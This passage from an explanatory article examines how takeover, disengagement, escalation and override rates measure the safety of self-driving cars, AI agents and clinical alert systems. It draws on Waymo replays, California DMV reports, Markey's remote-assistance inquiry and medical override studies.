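|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
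| Pedestrian or cyclist walks or rides into the car | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Most of the actual contacts were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Nearly all the angled collisions and sideswipes happened only in simulation, because a safety driver had prevented them on the road. Of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, five were simulated. Counting only real crashes would therefore underestimate how many collisions would have happened without a safety driver, and give the wrong picture of what kinds they would have been.

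### How far to trust a replay

Replays greatly narrow the range. Waymo found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, which implies more than 29,000 takeovers. In the worst case, the number of contacts without safety drivers could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to more than 29,000. Using replays, Waymo estimates 46, excluding one collision in a car that had no safety driver. But if Waymo was wrong about just one in a thousand of the replays it judged harmless, the number of simulated contacts would double. Most takeovers have nothing to do with safety, as Waymo says, and are easy to judge, so the errors would be concentrated in a much smaller group of close calls.

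Some errors tend to make the software look safer than it is. Waymo uses its model of human reactions only when the first replay shows an overlap, so the model can remove a predicted contact but cannot add one. Suppose that the safety driver brakes sharply and a car in the next lane swerves away in response. The replay removes the braking but keeps the swerve it caused, so it may show no overlap where there would have been a crash. Waymo acknowledges that some events it counted as harmless might have ended in a collision, for instance if the other driver had been distracted. It also acknowledges that some simulated collisions might never have happened.

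The model gives a single response for each situation, although real drivers differ in how fast they react. Analysts also have to decide whether the other person would have reacted at all. In one late-night case, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car in the wrong lane. Waymo assumed the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so the replay ended with the vehicle hitting the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. That assumption seems reasonable, and it counted against the company, but a different analyst could have recorded no contact. Waymo suggests giving each replay a probability of contact in future, which would at least make this uncertainty visible.

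The monitor's caution also affects how reliable simulated replays are. If a driver takes control half a second before a collision, the simulator has very little to predict. If a more cautious driver takes control five seconds earlier, the simulator has to predict five more seconds of behaviour from everyone nearby, and its errors have more time to grow. If two companies use the same simulator, the one with more cautious drivers could therefore get less reliable results.

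Adding simulated contacts to actual ones also mixes two standards of evidence, which radiologists call differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive test for a blood clot, while researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. The effect of mixing standards depends on how good the second one is. Waymo's count uses what happened on the road when nobody intervened and the results of Waymo's simulator when someone did.

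Waymo built the software, trained the drivers, wrote the simulator and published the result. Its models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the replays. The company has a reason to want accurate replays, because its engineers use them to find and fix faults. But because it also publishes the safety figure, it has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour. With only 29 simulated contacts, a few such decisions would noticeably change the total.

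A company can partly test its simulator on ordinary driving by starting a replay at a moment when nobody took over and comparing the result with what happened. This shows how well the simulator handles situations that drivers judged safe, but the estimate depends on situations they judged dangerous. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) tests simulators against real data using Manski's bounds, which hold no matter what unrecorded information influenced people's actions. The test can show that a simulator is wrong, if its predictions fall outside the bounds, but can't show that it is right. It would be very weak for Waymo's takeovers, because almost any answer between 20 and 29,000 would pass.

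### Crash counts with a monitor aboard

Waymo's replays also show roughly how many crashes a supervised crash count misses because a monitor prevented them. Its supervised cars had 19 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million miles. Adding the 27 contacts that occurred only in replays without the safety driver raises the rate to 7.5. By this estimate, the drivers prevented 59% of the 46 contacts.

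Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, had 14 reported crashes in about eight months over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. For most of those miles, a monitor who could intervene was aboard. No one outside Tesla knows how many crashes those monitors prevented. If they prevented the same share as Waymo's drivers, the cars would have had about 34 crashes without them, but Tesla's monitors may have been much better or worse. An outsider would need the number of interventions to calculate even an upper bound.

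Monitors can also cause crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. One was formally classified as a "remote operator collision". If a remote operator causes a crash that the software would have avoided, the crash count overstates the software's failures and is no longer a safe lower bound on the crashes that would have happened without intervention.

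In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA was in contact with the company within a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). By mid-November, the Cybercab had been in eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Without the mileage, this count gives no rate to compare with the earlier 14. Remote operators can also still monitor a car that has no steering wheel. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that five interventions by remote operators cast doubt on the company's claim that its robotaxis drive themselves.

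Tesla says its Full Self-Driving software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The supervised version in customers' cars requires the owner to watch the road and take over when necessary, so its collision rate also depends on the owner. Motorhead disputes the claim and calculates from federal reports that supervised crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Crashes with an airbag deployment rose by 160% in a year on highways, to 536 in January to September 2026, and by 186% on other roads, to 414.

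City driving also grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had stayed the same. Owners may be watching less closely as they come to trust the software. To separate these explanations, Tesla would need to know how often owners took over and what the car would have done if they hadn't.

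## Takeover rates: California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Nobody outside Tesla knows how often its customers take over, but the equivalent figure for cars being tested in California used to be public. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements each year, along with the miles its cars had driven in automated mode. Journalists and campaigners used the reports to calculate miles per disengagement and compare the companies. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026.

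### The legal definition

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, counted two kinds of event as disengagements. One was a deactivation of the automated mode on detection of a "failure" in the technology. The other was a deactivation in a situation where safety "requires" the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control". A similar clause covered cars without a driver.

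Which takeovers a company reports depends largely on how it interprets the word "requires". If a driver takes over because a cyclist wobbles, safety required the takeover only if the car would otherwise have done something dangerous. The driver has to judge this in a second or two, and the company's staff have to judge it again when they compile the report. They might include the event because the driver believed the takeover was necessary, or leave it out because a simulation suggests that the car would have stayed safe without it.

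"Immediate" and "failure" are also open to interpretation. A driver who sees roadworks well ahead and calmly takes the wheel has time to spare, so a strict reader could exclude the event even if the car couldn't have found a way past them. If a car waits at a junction until the drivers behind start honking, one company might call that a failure and another slow driving. The rule also didn't specify whether the car or the driver had to detect a failure.

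Read literally, the definition excludes many takeovers, such as precautionary ones and those at the end of a shift. Waymo adopted this narrow reading in its report for 2016 and quoted the DMV's explanation that the definition was meant to spare companies from reporting every routine disengagement. But in *accelerating pace of learning* (2017), a public post about the same report, Waymo wrote that disengagements happen when a driver takes manual control of a car in autonomous mode. Anyone who relied on the post would have thought that the report counted every takeover.

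Those readings can produce very different rates. Waymo's study of 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, mostly in 2019, implies at least one takeover every 210 miles. In California in 2020, Waymo reported one disengagement every 29,945 miles. The roads and software differed, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 140. Most of the gap probably comes from takeovers that Waymo did not consider reportable.

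Other companies included events that a strict reading would exclude, such as the precautionary takeovers that Khan and colleagues found in many reports. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, an article about the 2016 reports, described the reports as covering hardware and software failures and cases where the driver "suspected a problem", which is a much weaker condition than safety requiring a takeover.

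The DMV's later descriptions are broader than its regulation. In a February 2026 press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, the DMV wrote that safety drivers had taken control because of a technology failure or "other concern". Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 reform, describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Some companies may have applied the rule that way, but its text didn't require this and Waymo evidently didn't do it.

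Depending on the reading, the operator of Fleet A from the first section could report disengagement rates that differ by a factor of 50 for the same driving. Only 2 of the fleet's 100 takeovers in 10,000 miles prevented a crash. If the operator reports every deactivation, the rate is one disengagement per 100 miles. If it reports only takeovers that prevented a crash, the rate is one per 5,000 miles.

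### What the companies reported

The published figures cover a very wide range.

| Reporting year | Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | 5,128 |
| 2016 | Eight other companies combined | Under 14 |
| 2020 | Waymo | 29,945 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |
| 2024 | Nuro | 2,044 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 |

According to totals in IEEE Spectrum, Waymo drove 635,868 miles in 2016, over 95% of the total for all nine companies, and reported 124 disengagements. The other eight reported 2,454 in fewer than 33,500 miles, which is more than 370 times as many per mile. Some of this gap must reflect better software, since Waymo had far more experience than anyone else. But Waymo also drove most of its California miles on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, and its narrow reading of the rule kept its count down. The totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

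Waymo's almost sixfold improvement from 2016 to 2020 is better evidence of progress than its lead over other companies, because a single company is more likely to keep the same reporting practice. That comparison still depends on Waymo's drivers being equally cautious and its routes equally difficult in both years.

In 2020, Waymo drove 5% more miles per disengagement than Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. Waymo reported 21 disengagements and Cruise reported 27, and chance alone would typically change each count by about five. Two more reportable takeovers by Waymo's drivers that year would have put Cruise ahead, so a couple of nervous drivers or borderline decisions by office staff could have reversed the order.

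Nuro's figure fell by 68% between 2024 and 2025, which means that its disengagements per mile roughly tripled. There are several possible explanations:

- The software got worse, or Nuro was testing new features that were not yet reliable.
- The cars drove on harder routes, or in busier traffic or worse weather.
- Nuro told its drivers to take over earlier, or hired new drivers who were more cautious.
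- Staff began to report takeovers that they would previously have left out.

Nuro was also moving in this period from running its own small delivery vehicles to supplying driving software for other companies' cars. That change could easily have affected the software, the routes and the drivers' instructions at the same time.

The model from the second section gives an idea of how different the explanations are. System B's monitor, with a threshold of 3, intervenes 23.5 times per 10,000 situations. If the threshold drops to 2.5, the monitor intervenes 75.8 times, about 3.2 times as often, with the same software. If the threshold stays at 3, the software would have to fail about six times as often to produce a similar increase. So a tripling of the rate could mean that the cars had become far more dangerous or that their drivers had become moderately more careful. (These are invented parameters,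 and nobody has published the real ones for Nuro.)

Companies had to report the cause of each disengagement, the type of road and who initiated it. If the car itself initiated nearly all of the additional disengagements in an increase, more cautious drivers would be an unlikely explanation. But companies had to report their miles only by vehicle and month, without separating motorways from city streets. An analyst could count the disengagements on streets but couldn't calculate their rate, so even the effect of different routes was hard to remove. Companies didn't have to report the software version or the drivers' instructions.

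### Who initiated the disengagements

Human drivers initiated about 86% of the disengagements in Khan and colleagues' federal study of 2022 and 2023. If they had intervened half as often, total disengagements would have fallen by 43% without any change to the software.

The 86% may include takeovers that were necessary, so it doesn't measure how many were needless. It is also an average over disengagements, so it mainly describes the companies that reported the most. In 2016, for example, Waymo drove over 95% of the miles but had fewer than 5% of the disengagements, so its cars would have had little effect on such an average. A company whose system usually hands back control by itself could be far from the average.

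### The case for publishing the reports

Despite these problems, the reports were valuable to outsiders because they gave the only standard public figure for how often test cars needed a person to take over between crashes. Every company had to cover the same twelve months, use the same form and give its mileage. Without the rule, companies could have published such figures only when it suited them.

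In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the disengagement reports to argue that self-driving cars still needed a human driver who could take control when the technology failed. The data can support this claim more easily than a ranking. Under the legal definition, a company that reported a disengagement was stating that its technology had failed or that safety had required a person to step in, and no company had an obvious reason to invent such events. Even if many disengagements were precautionary, a modest number of real failures would be enough to support the group's conclusion.

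The opposite argument, that a car with very few disengagements is ready to drive alone, is much weaker because drivers may have missed problems and the company may have left out takeovers that mattered. IEEE Spectrum reported that none of the 2016 disengagements led to an accident, but that is equally consistent with drivers preventing crashes and with drivers taking over when there was no danger.

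The reports also left out a lot of driving. According to the DMV's February 2026 release, companies did not have to include tests on private roads, tests in other states or simulations. A company could therefore test its least reliable software elsewhere and bring it to California once it had improved. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements that happened under a deployment permit, which they need to operate cars beyond testing. When a company moved its most reliable service from testing to deployment, those miles dropped out of the disengagement statistics. The remaining test miles might come from new cities or new vehicles, so the company's published rate could get worse even though its main service had become good enough to deploy.

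In the same release, the DMV wrote that the reports were meant to give insight into each company's activities and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". By then, companies were driving over 9 million test miles a year, compared with fewer than 670,000 in 2016. The warning is justified, but the DMV should expect people to compare disengagement rates when it publishes every company's disengagements and mileage in the same format.

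### Why the DMV dropped the reports

The draft rules that the DMV opened for comment in April 2025 still had a section on disengagement reports. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding them. Companies objected to the work of reporting disengagements and argued that they are less directly connected to safety than other measures, because drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV accepted these arguments and removed the section. On 28 April 2026 it announced the final rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months.

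The DMV said that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on how well the system performs, unaffected by companies' operational decisions or "conservative safety practices". The objection is reasonable, and critics had long complained that the metric rewards companies for being less cautious.

The companies had an interest in getting rid of a figure that could embarrass them, but RAND and Zhao et al. had already reached similar conclusions about it.

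One weakness in the DMV's explanation is that the old definition, read literally, excluded most of the precautionary and routine takeovers that the department blames the old rule for collecting. The department could have kept the definition and enforced a single reading of it, but it would then have had to check what safety required in thousands of separate events, which is the hardest thing to establish about a takeover. The new rule depends instead on whether something in the vehicle malfunctioned, which companies can often determine from their own records.

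### What replaced them

The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new testing rules, replaces disengagements with several other measures and changes how companies report crashes and mileage. The new reports on system failures, immobilizations, mileage and hard braking became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect.

| Measure | What triggers a report | Who can still influence it |
|---|---|---|
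| Takeover after a system failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction | Test driver and company |
| Immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck and needs a person's help to move | Remote and roadside staff |
| Hard braking | The system brakes beyond fixed limits | Test driver, by acting first |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation | Police officer and test driver |
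| Collision | A crash that federal rules make reportable | Test driver, by preventing it |
| Miles travelled | Driving in automated mode | Hardly anyone |

**Takeovers after a system failure** are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company must report each time a test driver took over in response to a malfunction that "prevents the automated driving system from reliably performing" its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

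This works well for a broken sensor or a crashed computer. The car's records show the fault, and it makes little difference whether the driver is nervous or relaxed, provided the driver takes over. If Fleets A and B each had two takeovers caused by such faults, both would report two instead of differing twentyfold.

Errors of judgement by the software are much harder to classify. Suppose a car misreads a cyclist's hand signal and starts to turn across the cyclist's path. Every component is working as designed, so a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, or that a single mistake does not affect driving "on a sustained basis". Another could argue that the system's performance was plainly degraded. The second reading has some support, because the rule lets companies list "type of software issue" and "actions of other road users" as causes. But if companies choose the first reading,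 some of the most important takeovers will no longer appear in any public count. The old definition covered these takeovers because safety required the driver to act.

Under a broad reading of the old rule, a driver's caution raised the number of reported takeovers, but under the new rule it could lower it. Suppose that a faulty sensor is about to make a car drift out of its lane. If a relaxed driver waits for the drift before taking over, the company reports a system failure. If a cautious driver takes over a few seconds earlier because the traffic looks awkward, the company may record a precaution that it doesn't have to report.

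Under the new rule, companies have to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't reduce the total by leaving out a takeover just because a simulation predicts there would have been no crash. Someone still has to decide whether the takeover was a response to a system failure.

The DMV can check a reported failure by asking for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before it, along with the steering and braking commands. But the monthly report omits takeovers that the company classified as precautionary, so the DMV can't ask about one unless it learns of it some other way. Outsiders can no longer see the number of precautionary takeovers either, so they can't tell when a company starts moving events from one category to the other.

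**Hard braking** depends much less on people. A company must report an event if the automated system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car that slows from 45 to 38 miles per hour in just over half a second would count. The vehicle's instruments can determine all of this, and the limits are the same for every company.

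The test driver can still prevent an event from being counted by taking over before the car brakes. If both fleets ran identical software, Fleet A would probably have fewer hard-braking events than Fleet B because Fleet A's more cautious drivers take over sooner. The measure therefore favors the cautious fleet, which the old reports made look worse. Driverless testing doesn't have this problem, so the measure is best suited to comparing driverless fleets that work on similar roads.

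Even then, a low number is not necessarily good. Hard braking is sometimes correct, as when a child is in the road, and a car that hits the child without braking records no braking event. The DMV adjusted its limits to avoid collecting "benign safety maneuvers" that might mislead the public. It restricted the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, but this leaves out most residential streets. Companies must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object". That should help identify cars that brake for nothing, although a car that mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian may record a pedestrian.

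An earlier version of the rules would have required applicants for driverless permits to explain every factor behind each braking event and what they had done about it. The DMV removed this requirement after companies complained about the manual work. The resulting count is less open to interpretation but also less useful for finding out why the cars braked.

**Immobilizations** apply only to driverless cars, which have no test driver. Companies must report how long a car was stopped before a person drove it, what the company tried first, and whether the car was on rail tracks or in the way of emergency vehicles. Remote assistants still affect the result, since good instructions may get a stuck car moving before anyone has to drive it, and a cautious assistant may stop a car that could have continued. The length of a stoppage also depends on how many staff the company has nearby.

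**Notices of noncompliance** rely on a police officer's judgement instead of the safety driver's. From 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a self-driving car may issue a notice, which the company must pass on to the DMV. One advantage is that the officer does not work for the company. But the number of notices depends on where police patrol and how readily they write them, so a company in a heavily policed district could receive more notices than one with worse cars elsewhere. In a supervised car, the test driver can also prevent a notice by taking over before the violation happens.

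Mileage and collision reports help interpret these counts. Companies now report miles every month, separately for testing with and without a driver, but still not by type of road. Every reported system failure includes coordinates, so an analyst can map the failures but, without mileage by road type, cannot calculate their rate on a given kind of street. In its February release, the DMV also said it planned to collect data from deployed cars, including mileage, immobilizations and system failures. The old reports had left out disengagements in those cars.

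The new figures can't be used to continue the old series. A company that reported 50 disengagements in 2025 and then reports 5 system failures in its first year under the new rules may have improved its cars, or it may have had 45 more takeovers that no longer count. Before the change, the DMV could have asked companies to report both measures for the same year, which would have shown how many disengagements were also system failures.

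## Escalation and override rates

Escalations and overrides usually depend on two thresholds, the system's and the human's, while takeovers depend mainly on the driver's. A bank's chat assistant hands over a case when its confidence falls below some level, and prescribing software warns a doctor when a dose looks risky enough. The bank's staff and the doctor then apply their own thresholds in deciding whether to go along with the system.

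Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of which are dangerous. Their software warns about 80 of the dangerous prescriptions and 120 safe ones. The doctors heed 90% of the warnings about dangerous prescriptions and override 90% of the warnings about safe ones, so they override 116 of 200 warnings, or 58%. The hospital then makes the software more cautious, and it warns about 90 dangerous prescriptions and 1,910 safe ones. The doctors respond to each kind of warning at the same rates as before, but they now override 1,728 of 2,000 warnings, or 86%. Someone who saw only the override rate might think they had become careless.

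In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) similarly found that a commercial alert system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides than an older one. They also reviewed 43 overridden alerts about drugs that doctors should not combine, and found no injuries. This is mildly reassuring, but 43 cases are too few to rule out harm in, say, one override in twenty.

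### How often a system is wrong when it doesn't ask

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a system that sorts cases into categories should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. If the system has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should answer only if p is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer when it is more than 80% sure, so the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

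Later work calls this approach *selective prediction*. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses *coverage* for the share of cases that the system handles itself and *risk* for its average loss on those cases. If the system passes every other case to a person, the escalation rate is 1 minus coverage, so it does not measure risk.

Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 cases and its confidence estimates are accurate. Its confidence is 99% in 600 cases, 90% in 200, 75% in 100 and 55% in the last 100.

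| Escalates when confidence is below | Escalation rate | Errors in the cases it keeps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 0% | 96 of 1,000 | 9.6% |
| 70% | 10% | 51 of 900 | 5.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 26 of 800 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 40% | 6 of 600 | 1.0% |

The 100 least certain cases contain 45 errors and the next 100 contain 25, but the 200 after that contain only 20. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the optimal rule always has diminishing returns like these. If the threshold is 80%, the next cases to escalate are ones where the system is just over 80% sure, so about a fifth of those escalations prevent an error, compared with a twentieth at a threshold of 95%.

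Suppose another bank's assistant is just as accurate overall but can't identify which of its answers are doubtful, so it escalates 20% of cases at random. It still gets 9.6% of the remaining cases wrong, about three times as many as the first bank's assistant at the same escalation rate.

Tests of AI agents show the same problem. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), raising the confidence an agent needed to act alone from 0.5 to 0.95 cut the share of decisions it made itself from 69% to 44%. At the lower setting, only 1 of its 251 independent decisions was invalid, and the agent could recover from it, so the extra escalations could prevent very little. Averaged over different shares of decisions kept by the agent, the error rate on those decisions was 0.019, compared with 0.145 if the same share were escalated at random. Two agents could therefore have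 identical escalation rates while one made more than seven times as many mistakes on the decisions it kept.

Systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, which determined whether a clinician should review the case. Two of the systems were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate when working alone. To meet a reliability target of 76%, the slightly more accurate one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other needed 29.6%. A fair comparison of escalation rates has to hold reliability fixed.

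Developers often don't choose an AI model's escalation threshold deliberately. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) asked eight language models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in that kind of case. After predicting, each model chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the decision to a person. The paper used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

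That threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, so the most cautious models would be expected to escalate more than half of their decisions even if they were always right. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%, but in the Qwen family the smaller model had the lower threshold. Average accuracy varied only from 75% to 80%, so a company that replaced one of these models with another could see its escalation rate jump even if the new model was about as accurate.

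Developers can correct this to some extent. Under Chow's rule, if an error costs four times as much as a person's time, a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini followed this rule in 65% of cases by default, and in 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the researchers let it reason for longer. Training a small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost raised its rate to almost 100%. But the prompt gave the model the accuracy figure, which is rarely available in real cases. When the researchers left it out, the trained model made up its own estimates and followed the rule about 84% of the time.

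### Seven self-driving companies that gave no rate

When a driverless car is unsure how to get past a road closure, it can ask a person in an operations centre for help. The industry calls this *remote assistance*, and each request is an escalation. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens and what share of the sessions change the car's driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that all seven declined to say how often. Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate and accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

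The companies' replies differed in how much they explained. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies" and that the truck company is confident in its approach. May Mobility argued that publishing its rate could mislead people, because the rate changes constantly as the technology improves and companies don't measure it in a standard way. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Tesla answered most of the senator's questions but skipped this one, and wrote at the end that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Zoox described how its staff help the cars but not how often.

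Motional also gave no rate, but it disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that the cars got better at going around obstacles, but not necessarily that they ask for help less often, because the share would also fall if requests for other reasons had increased.

Waymo gave the most detailed argument for withholding its figures, calling them trade secrets and the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well the cars drive. A Waymo car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. These are good reasons not to treat every request as a failure. However, in the same answer Waymo cites a fall in requests per mile as evidence of improvement, without giving the number. If the trend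 shows improvement, outsiders could learn something from the figures.

Waymo's staffing figures imply a rough upper limit on how often its cars get help from human assistants. The company has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, and its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Even if the assistants were busy every second, they could spend only about 11 seconds per mile, or less than two minutes per trip. If each request took ten seconds to answer, they could handle at most about one per mile. The true number must be lower, because assistants wait between requests and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean.

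Cruise, whose robotaxi service has since closed, was more open in 2023. The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. According to Teslarati, Cruise chief executive Kyle Vogt replied that this figure counted how often the cars started a remote session. Gizmodo reports that Vogt said the cars used remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and that a spokesperson said a session typically occurred every four to five miles, often because the car started it proactively.

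The same car can get help 3% of the time and once every four or five miles, although the first figure makes it sound almost independent and the second makes it sound barely able to drive itself. At an average of 12 miles per hour, 4.5 miles take about 22 minutes, and 3% of that is 40 seconds. So the car might get one 40-second session of help every 22 minutes.

Vogt also said that reducing the rate much further would bring little financial gain, and that having people review some situations was useful. Escalation was cheap, so under Chow's rule it made sense for the cars to escalate often. A rival with more expensive staff might have set its cars to escalate less often, and its lower rate would have been due to wages as well as software.

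If the seven companies had published their assistance rates, the public would have learned how much these services depend on people, which matters when a network fails or a company expands faster than it hires. Regular figures from one company could also have shown whether its cars were becoming more independent, as long as the conditions under which they asked for help stayed the same. Markey's report goes further and argues that frequent assistance would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Whether it would depends on how many requests the cars could have resolved themselves, so the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, which Markey also asked for, would have been at least as useful as the assistance rates.

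Neither figure would have shown how safe the cars are. A company could cut its rate by having cars request help only when they are completely stuck, which might make them more dangerous. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. That request would count the same as one that prevented a crash. To judge safety, the public would need to know how often cars make mistakes without requesting help and how often they make them after getting advice.

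### Good and bad overrides

When a person reviews a system's output, there are four possible results.

| | Person accepts it | Person reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| **System was right** | Correct result | Harmful override |
| **System was wrong** | Missed error | Useful override |

An override rate includes both useful and harmful overrides. To separate them, someone has to judge each case afterwards, as researchers have done for drug-safety alerts.

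In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records for 382 alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital.

| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert was relevant** (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Alert was irrelevant** (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

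Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and 96% of those overrides were appropriate, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. Overall, the reviewers judged 353 of the 382 responses appropriate, while a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 354 times. A high share of appropriate overrides can therefore mean that most alerts are useless, and it is weak evidence that doctors notice the important ones.

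The sample came from 20 kinds of alert that doctors often override, so these percentages don't describe the whole hospital. The reviewers also disagreed with one another a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well.

Even counting the overrides was difficult. An earlier study by the same team used computer logs and found an override rate of 61.9%. For the newer study, the researchers also counted cases where a doctor cancelled an order after an alert but placed the same order again within 48 hours. The logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of these turned out to be overrides. (The hospital had also changed its alert database between the studies, so the new definition may not explain the whole difference in rates.)

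Across hospitals, the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

Two of these studies looked at alerts about drug doses for intensive-care patients with weak kidneys. From 2009 to 2011, staff overrode 74% of the alerts, and 27% of those overrides were appropriate. In 2016 and 2017, they overrode 97%, and 87.5% of the overrides were appropriate. If the overrides that the researchers checked were typical, inappropriate overrides fell from about 54% of all alerts to about 12%, even though the override rate rose. The later study also covered alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. Staff overrode only 2.3%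 of these, but just 14% of the overrides were appropriate. A manager who looked only at override rates would have worried about the kidney alerts and missed the problem with overrides for older patients.

The override rate also depends on how hard the software makes it to proceed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different problems, so the difference isn't due only to the wording and force of the alerts. Still, if a hospital turned many of its warnings into reminders, its override rate would probably rise sharply even if its doctors' judgement stayed the same.

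### Overriding a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a chance to see whether people override a system when it is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks the highest-risk reports "mandatory", which means a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of the fault, the tool calculated some scores from wrong data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

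Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of those that the tool had assigned by mistake. They therefore noticed something in the faulty cases, but still followed most of the mistaken labels. ("Mistaken" here means only that correct data would have produced a lower score. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway.)

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the families they investigated, more than half of those with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, though nobody knows how many of the families they didn't investigate needed help. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still use the call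 and the county's records, and had experience making these decisions without a score.

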